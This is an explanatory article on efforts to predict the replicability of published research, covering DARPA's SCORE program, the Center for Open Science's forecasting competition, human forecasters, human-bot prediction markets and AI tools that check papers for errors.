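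The competition began in 2025 and attracted ten teams in its first round and fifteen in each of the next two, according to *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*. But using more algorithms reduces bias only if they make different mistakes. The Center gave the teams the same kind of training data, taken from existing replication studies, so their algorithms may well have made some of the same mistakes.

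In *Help Contribute to Assessments of Research Credibility*, the Center invited authors to volunteer their own papers for the prototype. Authors could correct the Center's summary of their claim. They then received one assessment from human experts and one from an AI system, and could point out errors in either. This is much better than scoring people's work without their knowledge. However, the Center planned to publish the numerical scores of any papers that were already public, but keep the full reports confidential unless authors agreed to release them. Other readers would therefore see the score without the explanation that might stop them misreading it.

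Governments can misuse standards of credibility without software. In 2025 the Trump administration issued an executive order called "Restoring Gold Standard Science", which promotes several practices that the Center campaigns for. Nosek told Brown that he liked the principles but objected to using them as a checklist, in which a study must meet every criterion before officials can rely on it. He said almost no research would qualify, because no study is perfect. Simple arithmetic supports his point, since a study with an 80% chance of meeting each of five independent criteria would have only about a 33% chance of meeting all five.

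Nosek's main worry was a double standard, because the order sets a very high bar for scientific evidence and none for ideology or intuition. He said high standards become a weapon when people apply them only to claims they dislike. He was criticising the order's criteria, not confidence scores, but a single number would make it easier to apply standards selectively. An agency could set a cutoff of 0.7, reject inconvenient studies that fell below it, and keep relying on beliefs that nobody had scored.

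The best argument for the scores is that readers already rely on cruder signs of credibility. People ask whether a study was published and peer reviewed, Nosek said, though everyone knows that publication doesn't make a finding true. Dishonest researchers already game those signs. Predatory publishers will print almost anything for a fee, and paper mills write fake studies and sell the authorship. Altmejd and colleagues said that reviewers, funders and hiring committees already make private guesses about which findings will replicate. Unlike those guesses, a published score is something anyone can check against the result of a replication.

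This is a good reply to anyone who would reject scores simply because people could game them or because they might be biased, since the signs of credibility in use now have the same problems. But it doesn't justify any particular score. A score calculated partly from journal citations and authors' h-indexes may just be those signs in a more scientific-looking form, and it would be worth using only if it predicted replications better than they do.

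## Did the scores work, and what did people say when the results came out?

When SCORE published its results in April 2026, Rajtmajer and colleagues reported that none of their three software systems could distinguish claims that replicated from claims that did not, which was the most important test. The teams had designed the systems to predict the judgments of human experts, but even on that task the systems achieved only "modest calibration".

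Calibration usually means that claims scored 0.7 replicate about 70% of the time. Rajtmajer and colleagues instead compared the spread of the machines' scores with that of the experts' scores. Software can match the experts' spread even if its scores carry no information about individual claims. Suppose experts give 0.7 to half of a set of claims and 0.3 to the rest. A program that assigned the same two scores by coin toss would match the experts' distribution almost exactly, but its high-scoring claims would replicate no more often than its low-scoring ones.

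The experts' scores contained information about replication, so a program that ranked claims the way experts did should have captured some of that information. The systems seem to have learned roughly how often experts give high scores, but not which claims should get them.

Earlier machine results had looked much better. A 2019 model by Altmejd and colleagues was right 70% of the time. In 2022, Penn State's Institute for Computational and Data Sciences put the accuracy of the university's bot market at about 90%, though the market scored only about a third of the papers. The Center for Open Science said the new findings suggested some caution about such results. One possible reason for the drop is that Altmejd and colleagues trained their model on studies from a few projects in psychology and economics and tested it on other studies from the same projects, while SCORE took its claims from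 a dozen fields.

### How well did people do?

Human forecasters did better than the automated methods. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) compared the two human teams' forecasts with the results of 37 replications. Each team used several methods to turn people's judgments into forecasts, and the median accuracy across methods was 73% for Replication Markets and 68% for repliCATS.

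The press release gave each team's best figure instead, which was 76% for Replication Markets and 78% for repliCATS. Out of 37 claims, that is 28 right against 29. The medians are also fairer, because anyone who picks the best of many methods after seeing the answers will tend to pick a lucky one. According to *repliCATS-SCORE*, a description of the team's data, repliCATS had 38 ways of combining its experts' judgments.

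Mody and colleagues also reported the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen claim that replicated scored higher than a randomly chosen one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5, and both teams had a median AUC of 0.76.

Neither team reached DARPA's goal of 80% accuracy, even by its best method. But 37 claims are too few to show how far short they really fell, since 28 correct out of 37 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 60% to 87%. The replications were also an imperfect standard for judging the scores, because van Aert and colleagues found that a single replication is often inconclusive.

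Suppose 50 of 100 claims would replicate, close to the 49% of 164 papers that did in SCORE, and a forecaster correctly classifies 76% of both the claims that would replicate and those that wouldn't. The forecaster would approve 38 claims that would replicate and 12 that wouldn't. If an analyst used only the approved claims, 24% of them would fail to replicate instead of 50%, but the analyst would also discard 12 claims that would replicate.

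### What did journalists and other scientists say?

Carl Zimmer reported in the *New York Times* on the day of the release that a scientific credit score "remains a dream" and that artificial intelligence could not make reliable predictions. Adam Russell, who had imagined the credit score while at DARPA, told him, "I knew this was a wicked problem." Brian Nosek said, "We're not there yet." He thought the AI was detecting some kind of signal but would have to become much more accurate before anyone could use it on its own. His colleague Andrew Tyner called the performance "still not that impressive", though he thought it might have some merit.

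These comments are more favorable than Rajtmajer and colleagues' finding that the systems failed to discriminate. Nosek and Tyner may have had newer systems in mind, because the Center had by then run two rounds of its public competition, and the second had gone much better than the first. Zimmer said the project had started in 2019, but he mentioned neither the competition nor the large language models that had come out since. A reader could easily have taken his article as an assessment of AI in 2026.

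The outside scientists in Zimmer's article were much more enthusiastic, but he quoted no outsider on whether the scores were any good. Dorothy Bishop, a psychologist at Oxford, said she didn't think there had ever been "anything on this scale before". Tim Parker, a biologist at Whitman College, found the low replication rate "very convincing". The economist Abel Brodeur talked about coding errors. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, described plans to pay for replications of key ideas and start a journal for them. Those plans respond to the replication rate and don't depend on scores.

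Some coverage was more positive. DIW Berlin, which has a researcher on the project, published a notice titled *Study on the Replicability of Social Science Research* (2026). It cited the *Times* as reporting that experts and AI models "can partly predict replication success". Zimmer had written that the AI's predictions were not entirely random, so this is defensible, but it groups the experts with the AI models even though their results were very different.

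Science Friday's radio segment *Why so many studies can't be replicated* (2026) barely discussed the scores. Its introduction said the project had checked thousands of papers and could replicate only half of them, although the replication rate came from 164 papers. Tim Errington mentioned the automated tools that DARPA had wanted, but nobody said how they had performed. Brodeur described the same problem that had led DARPA's planners to start the program. "I don't know which result I can really trust", he said, and he found this very annoying. He said he does not believe a new result until other researchers have found something similar three, four or five times.

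### Would newer AI do better?

When Brown asked Nosek why the machines had done so badly, he said the easy answer was "we don't know". He added that the program began in 2019, before researchers had large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. SCORE's teams used methods that were cutting-edge at the time: knowledge graphs, a market of trading bots and software that parsed the text of papers.

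The Center for Open Science could test this defense because it had not yet published the outcomes of SCORE's replications. It used them to judge the first two rounds of its Predicting Replicability Challenge, a competition with cash prizes for automated forecasts of any kind. Its 2025 launch announcement said such methods had "the potential to revolutionize" how researchers, funders and policymakers evaluate claims. Teams got the earlier replications to train on, plus the text of each new finding, details of the article and, where available, the effect size and p-value. They had to return a number between 0 and 1 for each finding.

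The Center scored the entries using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where a successful replication counts as 1 and a failure as 0. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the claim replicates and 0.64 if it doesn't, so confident mistakes carry a large penalty. Answering 0.5 every time gives 0.25, and picking numbers at random gives about 0.33.

A model needs only a little information to beat 0.25. The Center for Open Science said models would have to score below 0.20 consistently for automated forecasts to be a workable way of evaluating research. A model could score about 0.20 by sorting claims into two equal groups, with replication rates of 72% and 28%, and giving each claim its group's rate as the forecast.

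| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 132 from SCORE | 130 from SCORE | 41 on health behavior |
| Teams that beat 0.25 | 0 of 10 | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Replication rate, all claims | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Gap between top-rated and bottom-rated fifths | 4 points | 45 points (78% and 33%) | 32 points (61% and 29%) |

The Center for Open Science allowed each team up to three sets of scores in the first round and ranked it by the best one. Even so, every team did worse than a constant answer of 0.5 would have. The Center said that it is "much cheaper to select a constant value" than to build an AI system.

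In the Center's preprint on the first two rounds, *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, the median AUC rose from 0.53 in the first round to 0.66 in the second, and the median accuracy rose from 51% to 63%. Both were still below the human teams' medians, though the human teams judged a different set of claims. According to the preprint, the best models matched or beat earlier attempts to predict the same claims, depending on the comparison. Nosek told Brown that the machines were getting close to the human forecasters, and might overtake them in the third round or might have a ceiling.

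Nosek's defense is only partly convincing. Language models were also available in the first round, and by his own account they did terribly. Before the second round, the Center released the 132 outcomes from the first for training, and seven new teams joined. The forecasts may have improved because the tools were better, or because teams could now train on outcomes from the same program that supplied the questions. The competition was not designed to separate these explanations. The third round fits the training explanation somewhat better, since its claims came from a different project, the Replicability Project: Health Behavior, and performance fell.

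The Center for Open Science offered several reasons for the fall. The teams had seen the earlier outcomes and may have expected a replication rate about 10 percentage points higher than the actual rate. The subject matter was also different, and the sample was small, at 41 claims. The first reason can't explain much, because predicting 10 points too high on every claim adds only 0.01 (0.10 squared) to the Brier score of an otherwise well-calibrated forecaster.

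Luck could matter more. A well-calibrated team that gave every claim either 0.7 or 0.3 would average 0.21 in the long run, but on 41 claims it would score above 0.25 about 8% of the time. Seven of the 15 teams failed to beat 0.25. That many would be unlikely by chance if their scores were independent, but they all forecast the same claims, so a few surprising replication results could have hurt most of them at once.

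The Center thought poor calibration was probably a bigger problem than poor discrimination. Claims with the highest scores replicated much less often than the scores implied, but about twice as often as those with the lowest scores. The ranking could have been of some use to a funder choosing which claims to check first, but anyone who took a score of 0.9 to mean a 90% chance of replication would have been badly misled.

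The Center promised a more thorough analysis for autumn 2026, including how much the competition's entries improved on SCORE's own automated methods. A related contest, the Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament*, opens in December 2026 with $500,000 in prizes for its pilot. Its entrants will forecast the results of randomized trials from the researchers' plans, without a published result to judge.

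### Did people and bots do better together?

The team behind the bot market had hoped that people and bots would forecast better together than separately. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* describes an April 2023 trial in which 97 researchers traded in markets on 30 SCORE claims, five from each of six fields. Each market ran for 12 hours, and the replication outcomes were still unpublished. The team ran every market with bots alone and with people and bots together. In economics, sociology and psychology, it also ran markets with people alone.

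The team's own figures don't support its conclusion that the mixed markets "consistently matched or outperformed" both alternatives. The mixed markets were right about 16 of the 30 claims, while the bots on their own were right about 17. The bots' final prices all fell between 61 and 76 cents, so they forecast success for every claim and were right about the 17 that replicated.

The team compared the markets by average absolute error, which is the average gap between price and outcome. Averaged over the six fields, this was 0.45 for the mixed markets and 0.47 for the bots. Forecasting certain success for all 30 claims would have given a lower error, 0.43, because this measure, unlike the Brier score, can reward overconfidence. Brier scores calculated from the published prices are 0.246 for the mixed markets and 0.249 for the bots, hardly better than the 0.25 from answering 0.5 every time.

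In July 2026 a volunteer group posted a review of the trial on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints. The reviewers used AI models to help write it, and it is a good review. They noticed that the bots never forecast a failure, and said that beating that baseline was weak evidence for mixing people and bots. They also objected that the team gave no estimates of uncertainty, even though it had only five claims in each field on which to compare the kinds of market.

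The reviewers also found an inconsistency in the data for one sociology claim. Its human-only market has a final price of 23 cents, which should mean a forecast of failure, but the paper lists it as a forecast of success. If the price should have been 77 cents, the human-only markets' error in sociology drops from 0.536 to 0.428, almost the same as the mixed markets' 0.424. Sociology was the only field in which the mixed markets had clearly beaten the human-only ones.

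### Checking for errors instead

Other tools that appeared in 2026 look for mistakes in a paper's analysis. Errington told Science Friday that he already knew of tools that could rerun an analysis when given the data and code. He thought AI might go on to try many other reasonable analyses of the same data, but warned that some of its output would be "gobbledygook".

*Automatic computational reproducibility checks with Metacheck* (2026), a post on Daniel Lakens's blog, The 20% Statistician, describes one of the simpler tools, a program that doesn't need AI. It looks for ordinary faults in the files researchers share, such as a missing dataset or a file name that no longer matches the code, then tries to check whether the code produces the results in the paper. The program is similar to the library of small detectors that Suchow proposed to DARPA in 2017. *Automated reproducibility assessments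 in the social and behavioral sciences* instead tried language models on SCORE's papers, including 84 that human analysts had already reanalysed.

AI systems have quickly become better at finding errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how many known errors they could find in economics papers that evaluate policies. About 18 months earlier, the first reasoning models found around 30%. By February 2026 the best models found about five in six, and in July one found 99% in a test where each paper had a single error. The systems did worse when a paper contained several errors. Their confidence scores were also too poorly calibrated to show when a human needed to check the work.

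Success at finding errors in papers is weak evidence of success at predicting replication. In the study of text-message reminders and voting, a program can find the duplicated rows in the data file if the researchers counted some voters twice. But if they analysed everything correctly and happened to recruit an unusual group of voters, the files may contain no sign of the problem, and only a new sample will expose it. A paper's conclusion can also be right despite a coding error. In SCORE's own data, whether a result could be reproduced was only weakly related to whether it replicated.

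Error reports, however, are much easier to dispute than scores. An author can open the file to check whether rows are duplicated, but can't check a score of 0.4 that way. But tools for rerunning an analysis need the data, and SCORE found data available for only 24% of 600 papers it assessed, all from 2009 to 2018. Brodeur says that economists and political scientists now share their data more often.
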